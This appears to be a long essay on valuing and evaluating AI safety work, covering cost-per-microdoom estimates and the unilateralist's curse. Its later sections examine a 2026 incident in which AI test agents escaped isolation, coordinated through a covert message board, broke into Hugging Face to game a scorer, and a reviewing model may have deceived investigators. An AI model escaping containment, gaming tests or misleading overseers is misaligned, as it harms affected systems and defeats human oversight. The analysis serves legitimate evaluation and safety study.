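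The four probabilities multiply to 1.2%. By the founder's estimates, then, the project has a 1.2% chance of lowering the risk by half a percentage point and a 98.8% chance of making no difference, which averages to a reduction of 60 microdooms.

The experts' disagreement about the danger affects the estimate mainly through the fourth input. Lowering a 10% risk by half a percentage point removes a twentieth of it. The sceptics in the 2023 debate put the whole risk at 0.12%, so they can't accept that any project would lower it by half a point. If the method removed a twentieth of that 0.12% instead, the project would avert 0.7 microdooms, at a cost of more than $8 million each.

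The fifth input depends on what labs will do, which AI is making harder to predict. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems propose training methods and data to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception. The best methods significantly reduced the misbehaviour they targeted. The work came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. If labs can soon produce such research cheaply, the founder might lower the fifth input from 0.4 to 0.1, and each microdoom would cost $400,000.

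### How far the answer moves

Few people would claim to know any of these inputs to within a factor of two. The project averts 1,920 microdooms, at about $3,000 each, if every input is twice the founder's guess, and fewer than 2, at about $3.2 million each, if every input is half the guess.

Errors in the inputs may partly cancel. If each input is equally likely to be double or half the guess, and the errors are independent, the answer is 30 or 120 microdooms in 20 of the 32 possible combinations, and only 2 combinations give the extremes. But a founder who likes the project will probably be too optimistic about all five inputs, in which case the errors won't cancel.

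Some inputs can also be much further off than others. The true value of the first can be at most double the estimate, because a probability can't exceed 1. The fourth could be wrong by a factor of 100, since nobody has measured how much a safety method lowers the risk of catastrophe.

Simple mistakes can also distort an estimate. In *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, Hazem (2026) used an AI model to find sources and attributed a 0.75% probability of catastrophe to a group of forecasters whose actual estimate was 25%. A reader caught the error a month later. In a calculation that multiplies its inputs, this error would make the result 33 times too low.

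### What price is low enough

Whether $100,000 per microdoom is cheap depends on what else the money could buy. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026), written some years before its author posted it, proposes two limits. The lower limit, about $54,000 per microdoom, is all the money available for reducing existential risk divided by the total risk. Funders should be eager to support projects that cost less than that. The upper limit, about $30 million per microdoom, comes from an imagined project that employs 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years and prevents an otherwise certain catastrophe. A project that costs more per microdoom is probably a waste.

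The $6 million project falls between the limits, and it would still be well below the upper limit if all five inputs were halved. The limits are more than 500 times apart, so they are useful for identifying an absurd project but not for choosing between two plausible ones.

Earlier attempts to set a price varied even more. In the online discussion *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%* (2021), one participant, Linch, was comfortable paying about $1 million per microdoom, or three times that if a grant couldn't wait. Another multiplied the 7 billion people then alive by $5,000, the rough cost of saving a life through global health work, and took a millionth of the total to get $35 million per microdoom.

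The second method measures what safety is worth, but a donor with a limited budget needs to know which projects improve it at the lowest cost. NunoSempere compares this to headphones that are worth $6,000 to someone but sell for less than $500, so it would be foolish to pay $6,000 for them.

Linch warned in 2022 that the estimates were off the cuff, and worried that other people would base large decisions on them. One participant had reached a similar range by working backwards from someone else's opinion of how good the grants were, a method the participant called wrong. Readers may mistake similar figures for independent evidence when they are partly based on one another.

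### Comparisons that survive

Comparisons between similar projects are more reliable than the estimates themselves. If two groups want to build the same detection method and one is twice as likely to succeed, its project has twice the expected effect on risk, because the other inputs to the two estimates are the same and cancel out. Far fewer inputs cancel out when a founder compares a detection method with a course for students, so a twofold difference between those estimates is very weak evidence that one project is better.

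Participants in *Is there an AI safety GiveWell?* mostly doubted that anyone could rank AI safety groups as GiveWell ranks health charities. One suggested estimating what an extra million dollars would do under stated assumptions. Donors who expect AGI by 2030 could then use a different ranking from those who expect it in 2050.

A founder can also work backwards from a target cost. To reach $54,000 per microdoom, the detection project would have to avert 111 microdooms, which would require a 56% chance of adoption instead of 30%. The founder can ask labs directly whether they would adopt the method, though asking them won't improve the estimate of the risk removed. If a lab's head of evaluations agreed in writing to try the method, the founder might reasonably raise the chance of adoption to 60%.

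### Cost models of field-building

Field-building means recruiting and training people to work on a problem. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published cost models of several such programmes. It counted research years, weighted by the type of researcher, their ability and the relevance of their topic. It defined a programme's benefit as the expected number of these weighted years with the programme minus the expected number without it. The Center did not estimate how much the additional research would reduce risk, which would have required much stronger assumptions.

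| Programme | Cost | Weighted research years gained | Years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for students | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Workshop at a machine learning conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at the same conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

By these figures the social event was about 6,000 times as cost-effective as the fellowship. It would have produced a year of research for every $35, which is hard to believe. Readers could at least dispute the models' assumptions, which were stated openly. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* acknowledged that most of its assumptions came second-hand after "a short moment of thought", and that its authors hadn't discussed the Atlas figures with the fellowship's key organisers. In the comments on the student model, a reader looked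 for an assumption that scientists have ten times the ability of PhD students and couldn't find it in the published code, where every ability setting was 1.

The ranking of student and professional programmes depends heavily on how the value of research changes over time. The Center valued research 20% less for each year of delay, because early researchers can influence a small field's direction. At that rate, one year of research now is worth about six years of research eight years from now, when a current third-year undergraduate might finish a PhD. Someone who thinks research becomes 20% more valuable each year, because better models will be available to study, would give up a year of research now for less than a quarter of a year then.

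Later attempts measured outputs that are easier to count. Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), multiplied the minutes people spent watching each channel by scores for the audience and the message, then divided by cost. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* replied that minutes are the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act. A ten-minute video that persuades one engineer to change jobs may do more than an hour-long one that a million people enjoy. *GiveWell for AI safety* (2025) tried to evaluate donations to a wider range of nonprofits, but it was based on only about 20 hours of work and couldn't cover the field's more than 50 organisations.

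Field-building can cost little per person. According to *My guess for the most cost effective AI safety projects*, two organisers ran an edition of AI Safety Camp, a research programme for newcomers, with 133 participants. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* argues that some people in technical and policy jobs might do more good by bringing others into the field. But a low cost per participant doesn't show how many participants would have entered the field anyway. A founder planning a training programme needs to estimate that number and how soon graduates will become useful, and can get evidence about both within a few years.

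### Whether invented numbers help

While raising money for Coordinal, co-founder Ronak Mehta refused to write estimates of this kind. Mehta thought they were meaningless and expected intelligent funders to see the argument without them. After the organisation wound down, Mehta called the refusal a matter of ego and thought it had probably been a mistake.

A commenter urged Mehta not to draw that lesson, arguing that made-up numbers are arbitrary and that nobody has reason to think they are accurate enough to guide a decision. Mehta replied that one potential funder had turned Coordinal down for not having an estimate. Mehta added that funders need some way to compare applications, and that making an estimate can improve a founder's calibration even when the result is too imprecise to act on.

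Mehta's first point, about persuading funders, doesn't answer the commenter's objection, because a number can help win a grant and still be arbitrary. The point about calibration is partly right. People become better calibrated by comparing forecasts with results. A founder can find out whether the method worked and whether labs adopted it, so forecasts of those two inputs can improve with practice, but nobody will ever observe 60 microdooms.

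Estimates also help people find out why they disagree. Two founders who disagree about whether a project is "promising" may find that they differ only on how widely it would be adopted. Estimates lose this benefit if a founder chooses the answer first and adjusts the inputs to fit, and an applicant who knows the funder's price limit will be tempted to do that. Writing the estimate before looking up the limit reduces the temptation. Giving ranges instead of single figures makes readers less likely to mistake a guess for a measurement.

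### Projects that could raise the risk

The calculation so far assumes that a failed project has no effect on risk. Suppose the detection project could also raise the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, or 1,000 microdooms. A 6% chance of that would cancel the whole expected benefit (0.06 × 1,000 = 60). If the chance were 2%, the project would still avert an expected net 40 microdooms, at $150,000 each. If it were 10%, the project would add an expected net 40 microdooms.

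The harm in this example is only a fifth as large as the half-point benefit, but a 6% chance of harm would cancel the expected benefit because the benefit has only a 1.2% chance of happening. To compare them fairly, the founder has to break the harm into steps too, rather than weigh a carefully discounted benefit against a harm that merely sounds possible.

Harm can come about in several ways:

- **Speeding up dangerous abilities.** A tool that automates safety experiments can probably automate other AI research too. A published test of a dangerous ability gives developers who want that ability something to aim at.
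- **False assurance.** Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and a lab puts strong safeguards on all of them. It then adopts a test that catches 70% of the dangerous ones, and drops the safeguards on every model that passes. Three models in a hundred are now both dangerous and unprotected, where before there were none.
- **Hardening political opposition.** A clumsy campaign can persuade one party that AI safety belongs to the other, and a better bill may then fail two years later.
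- **Crowding out better work.** If the same money and staff would otherwise have averted 75 microdooms, a project that averts 60 costs the field 15. The founder has to count this separately from the fifth input, which only covers somebody else doing the same project.

These harms are often harder to estimate than the benefits. *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?*, by a co-founder of Coordinal, lists, among the options for a controversial startup, going with one's gut feeling that it will do more good than harm. But several people may be judging the same idea, in which case the most optimistic of them decides whether it goes ahead.

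### The unilateralist's curse

When any one of several well-meaning people can take an action that affects everyone, the person who most overestimates its value is the most likely to take it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits from England in 1859 and released them in Australia. He expected them to do little harm. Many other people could have released rabbits but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

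In an AI safety version of their model, five groups separately consider publishing a way to get around an AI system's safeguards, hoping that labs will fix the weakness. The true value of publishing is −1, so none of them should. Each group's estimate equals the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A group publishes if its estimate is above zero, which requires an error of more than 1. Each group has a 16% chance of making an error that large. The chance that all five hold back is 0.84⁵, or about 42%, so the chance that at least one publishes is 58%. With ten groups, it would be 82%.

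If N groups could each carry out a project of true value V, and F is the cumulative distribution of their errors in estimating V, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − F(−V)ᴺ. This can happen even if none of the groups is selfish, reckless or biased.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three kinds of remedy. The groups can share their evidence and reasoning before deciding. If they can't talk, each can lower its estimate by asking what the project would be worth if the others had all judged it more harshly. Or the groups can keep their own opinions but hand over the decision, for example to an existing institution, a majority vote or one chosen member. The table applies some of these rules to the five groups. It also shows what happens to a good project with a true value of +1, because a rule that stopped every project would be useless.

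| Rule | Bad project goes ahead | Good project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Each group acts if its own estimate is above 0 | 58% | Over 99% |
| Each group acts only if its estimate is above 1 | 11% | 97% |
| One chosen group decides for all | 16% | 84% |
| The majority decides | 3% | 97% |
| The groups average their estimates | 1% | 99% |
| Any group can veto | Under 1% | 42% |

Consulting the other groups removes most of the danger while stopping very few good projects. Giving every group a veto is a poor remedy, because the most pessimistic group then decides. A founder who drops an idea whenever one respected person dislikes it is giving each of those people a veto.

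Groups can't always share their evidence, because they may not know who else is considering the project and the evidence may be dangerous to spread. Who votes also matters. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who judged an action harmful may never have acquired the ability to take it, so a vote among those who can act leaves out some of its critics. An AI safety founder who consults only other founders with similar projects has the same problem.

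### The case against deference

*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that people already face strong pressure to do nothing. They want to conform, they are loyal to their friends, and institutions punish dissenters or refuse to fund them. Adding a rule of deference would slow progress further. The essay lists people who did great good against the wishes of those around them, including Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved people escape, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands.

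Bostrom and colleagues accept that universal deference might not have improved history, but they reply that people may remember successful rebels better than failed ones. They also think the unilateralist's curse may have done some good in the past by offsetting too much obedience. If so, it becomes more dangerous as scientists grow more independent.

A commenter on the essay proposed "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which would let people form their own views without acting alone. Another commenter pointed out that a majority may contain only one independent opinion if everyone in it follows the same guru. So five objections from one influential essay should count for little more than one objection.

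Armstrong (2016) argues in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the curse is more serious when no later stage will catch a mistake. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because years of trials exist to catch the dangers. Optimism is harmless there and even useful. Later checks tend to be missing for rare disasters, weakly regulated fields and new technologies, and Armstrong thinks future AI fits all three descriptions.

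A founder can start a course without asking permission. But they have good reason to consult several people with different views before publishing a dangerous method or lobbying for an untested law, including some people who have decided against similar projects. If most of them think the project would do harm, the founder's confidence isn't enough reason to go ahead.

### Whether safety work started the race

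The most serious accusation of harm concerns the whole field. NunoSempere writes that the rationality community, an online movement whose members worried about AI risk early, was involved in creating DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose success then attracted less scrupulous imitators. On this account, warnings that AI could become extremely powerful also advertised it to people who wanted that power. *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* quotes a speaker who raised the same concern and thought that effective altruists hadn't grappled with it enough. It also quotes the head of Conjecture, an AI safety company, who in 2020 was advising very good machine learning engineers to consider working for OpenAI or DeepMind.

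If the accusation is right, the harm could outweigh everything else in the estimates. NunoSempere guesses that the AI safety community has lowered existential risk by between 0.01 and 2 percentage points, and from this estimates that technical research costs $18,000 to $12.5 million per microdoom. The calculation deliberately leaves out any harm. If the community also brought forward the race between labs, and this raised the risk by 3 percentage points, its overall effect was negative even if its other work lowered the risk by the full 2 points.

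NunoSempere considers three replies. Funders could restrict themselves to work that seems hard to misuse, such as interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model, but safety work could still draw attention to AI's power. Funders could also accept that some grants will do harm, which is reasonable as long as they actually subtract that harm from the benefits they expect. The third reply is that the harm has already happened, because everyone now knows that AI matters.

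The third reply is strong against the claim that one more safety organisation will attract attention to AI. It is weaker against the concern that safety work may have helped labs in other ways, by sending them engineers, supplying techniques that improved their products and lending them a good reputation, all of which still happen. Defenders of the early work can add that somebody would probably have founded similar labs anyway, perhaps with less concern for safety. Nobody can check this, and founders of labs would have a motive to believe it.

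The founder of a new nonprofit can ask which lab would gain most from a project, and whether the project would still be worth doing if that lab used the results mainly to move faster. It is much easier to answer yes for a whistleblower's legal fund than for a better method of controlling models, where the answer may depend on the lab.

### Time pressure and the size of the bet

Short timelines favour projects that finish quickly. If the detection method takes three years and the founder thinks there is a 30% chance it will arrive too late, its expected value falls from 60 microdooms to 42. A rival project that could be ready in six months, with a 10% chance of arriving too late, falls from 50 to 45 and becomes the better choice.

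In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, a participant says that people almost always want to act as if timelines are short, because they have more influence if that turns out to be true. If AGI is decades away, thousands of people who haven't yet entered the field will have time to do the work. Short timelines make it more likely that nobody else would have done an urgent project, but they also make the project less likely to succeed. A founder who considers only the first effect will overvalue urgent projects.

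Time pressure is a poor reason to skip a check for harm. If a month of outside review cut the chance of the 0.1-point harm from 6% to 3%, it would avert 30 microdooms in expectation. The delay would reduce the project's expected benefit by about 1 microdoom at the Center for AI Safety's 20% annual discount, and by between 3 and 4 even if the project lost half its value every year.

The founder also has to decide whether to spend the $6 million on one project or try several first. Twelve pilots at $250,000 each would use half the money. Suppose each has a 10% chance of finding a project that would avert 120 microdooms if given the other half. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%, so running the pilots first would avert about 86 microdooms in expectation, compared with 60 for the single large project.

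This advantage depends on the pilots being different. All twelve might rely on one assumption that has a 50% chance of being true. If each pilot has a 20% chance of success when the assumption is true and no chance when it is false, the average chance per pilot is still 10%. But the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 47%, and the expected value falls to 56.

Pilots can also be too small to show anything. A commenter on *Retrospective lessons from the failed alignment startup* argued that small efforts are inefficient and that startups need a minimum scale. Linch would in principle have paid the same price per microdoom for a tiny project as for a large one, but doubted that anyone could reliably estimate such a small effect, and noted that the assessor's time might cost as much as the work.

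Accounting for possible harm changes the ranking again. If each of the twelve pilots has even a 1% chance of raising the risk by 0.1 percentage points, their combined expected harm is 120 microdooms, more than the 86 they were expected to avert. Running many small bets therefore suits work that would waste only money and time if it failed, such as prototypes and private tests.

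## Measuring work meant to prevent a catastrophe

Founders can't check an estimate of 60 microdooms by waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens, so they have to look for evidence in near misses, in the decisions their work changed and in how AI systems behave.

### What a quiet decade proves

Suppose an organisation cuts the chance of a catastrophe over the next ten years from 10% to 9.9%. That is 1,000 microdooms, an extraordinary result for one nonprofit. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then 0.901, compared with 0.900 if the organisation achieved nothing. A donor who first thought it equally likely that the work had succeeded or achieved nothing, and then saw ten years without a catastrophe, should be 0.901 / (0.901 + 0.900) = 50.03% confident that it succeeded.

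A catastrophe would hardly count against the organisation either, since it would lower the donor's confidence only to 49.75%. The donor would need about 2,650 consecutive decades without a catastrophe to reach 95% confidence on that evidence alone.

A medical researcher would want a trial, with some worlds getting the organisation and others not. The usual standard allows a 5% chance of finding an effect that isn't there and requires an 80% chance of finding one that is. The number of worlds needed in each arm is roughly

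n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.1 and p₂ = 0.099, this gives about 1.4 million worlds in each arm. An organisation that halved the risk, from 10% to 5%, would still need about 430 in each arm. The small size of the effect is therefore only part of the problem, because there is only one world to observe, and if the catastrophe were human extinction, nobody would survive to record the result.

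### Scoring near misses

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a milder version of this problem. Reactors very rarely melt down, so a count of meltdowns can't show whether this year was safer than last. Since 1979 the Commission's accident precursor programme has instead studied lesser incidents and scored each by the chance that it would have led to core damage.

To score an incident, an analyst takes a model of that plant, marks the equipment that failed as failed, and leaves everything else at its normal failure rate. Suppose a reactor loses its main supply of cooling water. The first backup pump fails one time in 50, the second fails one time in 20 when the first has failed, and the operators then fail to improvise a solution one time in 10. The score is the chance that all three fail, which is 1/50 × 1/20 × 1/10, or 1 in 10,000. If inspectors later find that the first pump was broken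 that day, the score rises to 1 in 200, even though the outcome was the same.

The Commission counts an incident as a precursor if it adds more than one in a million to the chance of core damage, and as a significant precursor if it adds more than one in a thousand. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole almost through the lid of the reactor vessel. No accident followed, but analysts put the added chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000. Scoring incidents this way lets the Commission learn from dozens of them without waiting for a disaster.

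AI incidents have occurred, but they are not yet scored for severity. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data. According to a complaint the California Attorney General filed in November, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That count alone doesn't measure risk. Eighty agents that each opened a forbidden web page would matter less than one that broke into a hospital's computers. The count would also rise if OpenAI ran more tests or watched its agents more closely.

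To score the Hugging Face break-in, an analyst would have to identify what was still preventing something much worse. The agents had already escaped their environment, and nobody was monitoring their reasoning. The main remaining safeguard was that they were trying to pass a test and were not trying to do wider damage. The score therefore depends on how often similar agents would do severe harm in other circumstances, a question that the outside investigators OpenAI invited had agreed not to cover. Nobody has failure rates for the restraint of AI agents comparable to the decades of data nuclear engineers have for pumps and valves.

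The labs' own safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards a more capable model needs, run into the same difficulty. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, treats Anthropic's first framework as a measurement model, which estimates the unobservable risk of catastrophe from things people can observe, such as test results. The estimate is invalid if it doesn't track the risk, and unreliable if two assessors would classify the same model differently. Kasirzadeh also warns that several models, each below the threshold for danger, might exceed it together. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents collaborated, and testing any one of them alone would have missed much of what they could do together.

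### The argument over Y2K

When prevention works, people may conclude that there was never any danger. Many programs written before the 1990s stored years as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900. By the usual estimates, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and repairing them. On 1 January 2000 very little broke, and people have argued ever since about whether the repairs worked or were mostly unnecessary.

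Sceptics of the Y2K repairs, such as the economist John Quiggin, pointed out that Italy, Russia and South Korea had done relatively little to prepare, yet had few serious failures. They argued that if the repairs had prevented a disaster, the countries that neglected them should have suffered one.

Defenders reply that some of these countries depended less on old software, and that all of them benefited from other people's repairs. When a software company fixes its product, customers everywhere get the new version. Suppose these fixes prevented 90 out of every 100 failures in each country, and a national repair programme prevented 8 of the remaining 10. A country with a programme would have 2 failures and a country without one would have 10. Someone comparing the two would conclude that repairs had prevented 8 failures in the first country, when they had prevented 98.

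The comparison is better evidence about the last part of the spending than about the rest. Many faults turned out to be easy to fix after they appeared, so some organisations could have waited, but that doesn't show that all of them could have.

Engineers could test for the Y2K bug more directly by copying a system, setting its clock forward and seeing whether the unrepaired version failed. Some systems also failed in actual use. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Both kinds of evidence show that the faults existed and that repairs removed them, but neither shows how bad it would have been if thousands of systems had failed on the same morning.

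AI safety has no equivalent of Italy, because every lab in every country can use a published safety method. But researchers can often do something like setting the clock forward, by running the same model with and without a safeguard. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how readily a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure during the same kind of task. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the software and instructions that ChatGPT customers get. OpenAI also ran its current monitors over records of the incident and concluded that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight, so this result is weaker evidence about future attacks than about the one in July.

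### From outputs to the behaviour of AI systems

Most nonprofits can't run such a test on a lab's models, so they have to use proxy measures. The table lists five kinds, from weakest to strongest, for a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour.

| Evidence | Example | How someone could game it | Counterfactual question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | The group publishes 12 reports | Split one finding into three reports | Would anyone have missed them? |
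| Attention | Researchers and journalists cite the test | Pick alarming claims or fashionable topics | Would readers have heard the same thing from somebody else? |
| Adoption | A lab runs the test before each release | Count a lab that ran it once and ignored the result | Would the lab have built its own? |
| Changed decisions | A lab delays a release after a bad result | Take credit for a delay the lab had already planned | What did the lab intend to do before it saw the result? |
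| Changed behaviour of AI systems | The released model deceives its users less often | Train the model on the test itself, so that only the score improves | Would the lab have fixed the model anyway? |

A nonprofit's outputs, such as reports, have always been weak evidence that its work reduces risk, and AI has made that evidence weaker. When METR investigated the Hugging Face incident, its AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis in six working days, but METR considered much of it hard to follow and some of it wrong.

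The ranking reflects how close each measure is to the founder's goal, but results on the closer measures are harder to attribute to the nonprofit. The nonprofit knows that it wrote the 12 reports, but it may never find out why a lab's next model behaves better. In its *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025), METR told its supporters that it had caught models cheating when it monitored their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. METR thought the same method might catch plans for more serious harm. About a year later, OpenAI made such monitoring compulsory for tool-using training and evaluations of its most capable models. METR's work may have contributed to that decision, but OpenAI already had a large monitoring programme, and the recent behaviour of its own agents was a strong reason to extend it.

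A founder can collect some of the missing evidence in advance. Before handing over a test result, an evaluator could ask the lab's head of safety to write down what the lab plans to do with the model. If the plan changes in 3 cases out of 20, the evaluator has a reasonable estimate of how often its results matter, and can't claim credit for the other 17. A lab that wanted to please the evaluator could write down a reckless plan to make the result look influential, so it helps if the note goes to someone other than the evaluator.

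Asking users afterwards what they would have done without the work is cheaper but less reliable, because people forget and tend to be kind to an organisation that helped them for free.

### Tracing one contribution

The Canadian evaluator John Mayne developed contribution analysis around 2000 for cases where a result had several causes and nobody can run a trial. The evaluator asks whether a sceptical reader should accept that a programme made a difference, rather than how much of the result it caused. The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is a good test case because the people involved published so much about it.

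OpenAI had been testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems. Its models had never solved 198 of them, and some may be impossible. From 8 July, stuck agents discovered they could leave each other messages in a system meant for installing software. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI linked its own agents to the attack on 20 July. Nine days later, it agreed terms with METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI control, for an outside investigation.

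The evaluator first states a claim precise enough to test. "The investigation made AI safer" is too vague. Three narrower claims are that the public learned things from the investigation that it wouldn't have learned otherwise, that the investigation improved OpenAI's understanding, and that it led to better safeguards.

The next step is to write out the theory of change, which lists what has to happen for the investigation to work. OpenAI has to give the investigators real records, and the investigators have to find something that OpenAI had missed or wouldn't have published. OpenAI or somebody else then has to believe the investigators and change a safeguard, and the change has to make a worse incident less likely.

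Then the evaluator looks for existing evidence on each link. The evidence on access is good. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI first provided about 285 records of agents' work, picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out that the set was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a much larger one. To check the new set, they tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them. They concluded that the agents in the set had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages.

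The investigators also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer, not to steal the answers to the test, as many people had assumed. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce an answer to any problem, but they believed the scorer would check how they had got it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. A search of all the records found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

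The evidence after that is weaker. OpenAI's technical report says the outside assessment "informed its own analysis", but gives no example. OpenAI's published summary doesn't credit METR or Redwood with any of the many new safeguards it lists, which include stricter isolation, mandatory monitoring and training that rewards a model for stopping when a task is impossible.

The evaluator now puts the story together and looks for other explanations. There are several:

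- Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that it was responsible, so OpenAI would have had to explain itself anyway. The essay *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public* argues that the public knows about OpenAI's internal failures only because its agents happened to hit another company.
- OpenAI had also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its findings.
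- Fifteen states demanded transparency from OpenAI after the breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.
- OpenAI says that it was strengthening its safeguards partly because of the abilities of its next model, Astra, which it treats as a separate reason.

### Testing the explanations

The last two steps are to look for better evidence and revise the story. Process tracing, which political scientists use to explain single events such as the outbreak of a war, helps an evaluator decide what to look for. In a hoop test, the evaluator looks for evidence that must exist if the explanation is true, and rejects the explanation if that evidence is missing. In a smoking-gun test, the evaluator looks for evidence that would be very surprising if the explanation were false. Finding it strongly supports the explanation,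 but failing to find it proves little.

The claim that the investigation improved OpenAI's understanding can be true only if OpenAI had the findings before it finished its own report. It did, because the investigators gave it private drafts from their first visit onwards, so the claim passes this hoop test.

OpenAI's statement that the assessment informed its analysis is only weak evidence that it did. Suppose OpenAI had a 90% chance of saying this if it were true, and a 60% chance of saying it out of politeness if it weren't. An evaluator who began at 50% should move only to 60%. It is worth asking OpenAI for its internal drafts, because a July draft that gave the wrong motive for the attack, followed by a corrected version after the investigators' first visit, would be much stronger evidence. Suppose the evaluator had a 30% chance of finding such a pair of drafts if the claim were true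 and a 1% chance if it were false. Finding them would raise the evaluator's confidence from 60% to about 98%, while failing to find them would lower it only to about 51%.

The evidence for the claim about safeguards is weaker. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed that the investigation would not cover the effectiveness of safeguards or OpenAI's planned remedies. The investigators may still have had some influence on the decision to train models to give up on impossible tasks, since OpenAI had asked them whether the test contributed to the misbehaviour. But OpenAI's own figures also supported that remedy, since 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no model had ever solved.

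The claim about public knowledge is the best supported. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) credits METR and Redwood with counting the agents and explaining their motive, and describes OpenAI's own account as noticeably less technical than Hugging Face's earlier one. OpenAI might have written a fuller report if nobody else had been writing one, but that seems unlikely to account for all of the difference, because the investigators' report ran to 91 pages and covered a single week.

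### How independent the investigation was

OpenAI paid no fee for the investigation, though it supplied computing worth about $400,000. Redwood gets its money elsewhere. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes a $36 million grant to Redwood from Coefficient Giving. The limits on the investigators' independence came from the terms of access.

OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, which left out the agents' first message boards in May and the days after 13 July, when agents took over part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. The investigators couldn't run the model that did most of the damage. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, although they had secured the right to describe the terms of the investigation and to tell readers whether anything important was missing. METR also admitted considering, while drafting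 and editing, that a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders in future, but it stood by its conclusions.

The investigators also had far too many records to read themselves, so they gave most of them to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the reviewing model didn't make clear that this was malicious. The investigators said they couldn't rule out deliberate deception. A human team would have been more trustworthy, but couldn't have read the records in the time available.

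Some critics concluded that nobody should call the investigation independent. They wanted something closer to US air crash investigations, in which a public body has a right to the evidence and decides what to publish. Others replied that a limited outside report was much better than OpenAI's account alone, and that OpenAI had given the investigators more access when they asked.

Critics gained another argument when California later sued OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the company's spokesperson cited the separate independent report as proof of its openness. The state alleges that OpenAI had meanwhile answered its subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages. If that is right, OpenAI was more open with a nonprofit it had invited than with a government that had the legal power to demand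 answers. An evaluator in this position may do honest work and still help a company resist closer scrutiny.

The case is good evidence that three outsiders with access can establish important facts within a month, but not that evaluators prevent such incidents, because METR and Redwood arrived after this one was over. A lab that has already had to admit to an attack also has more reason to give outsiders access than one whose failures nobody has noticed.

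### Evaluations of AI safety organisations

Few evaluations of AI safety organisations go into nearly this much detail. In 2021 Nuño Sempere published short reviews of several organisations concerned with the long-term future, including 80,000 Hours, LessWrong and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. For each, he tried to list the questions someone would have to answer to quantify its impact. The answers were rough, but readers could see which ones they disagreed with.

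He also followed up 23 grants that the Long-Term Future Fund made in 2018 and 2019. About half had gone as well as expected or better, and for about a quarter he found too little information to judge. He mostly judged whether grantees had done what they set out to do, which is very different from judging whether the risk had fallen.

Training programmes have published more data than most, usually from surveys of their own alumni. In a 2024 MATS survey, about three-quarters of the alumni who replied said they were working on alignment. People who have left the field are probably less likely to answer such a survey. If half of a programme's alumni reply and three-quarters of those work on safety, the true share could be from 38% to 88%.

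A programme can estimate how many of its alumni would have entered the field anyway by also tracking the applicants it narrowly rejected. A survey of alumni alone can't show this, even if everyone responds. Suppose the programme spends $3 million on 100 fellows, and 70% of them are working on safety two years later. That looks like 70 new researchers at about $43,000 each. But if 50% of the narrowly rejected applicants are also working on safety, the programme has added only about 20, at $150,000 each.

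With 60 people on each side of the line, the difference of 20 percentage points has a margin of error of about 17 points, so the true cost could be anything from about $80,000 to $1 million per additional researcher. Several years of data would narrow this range, and a programme could get an even better estimate by choosing at random among applicants it can't tell apart. It would also have to consider whether its fellows took jobs that equally good people would otherwise have filled.

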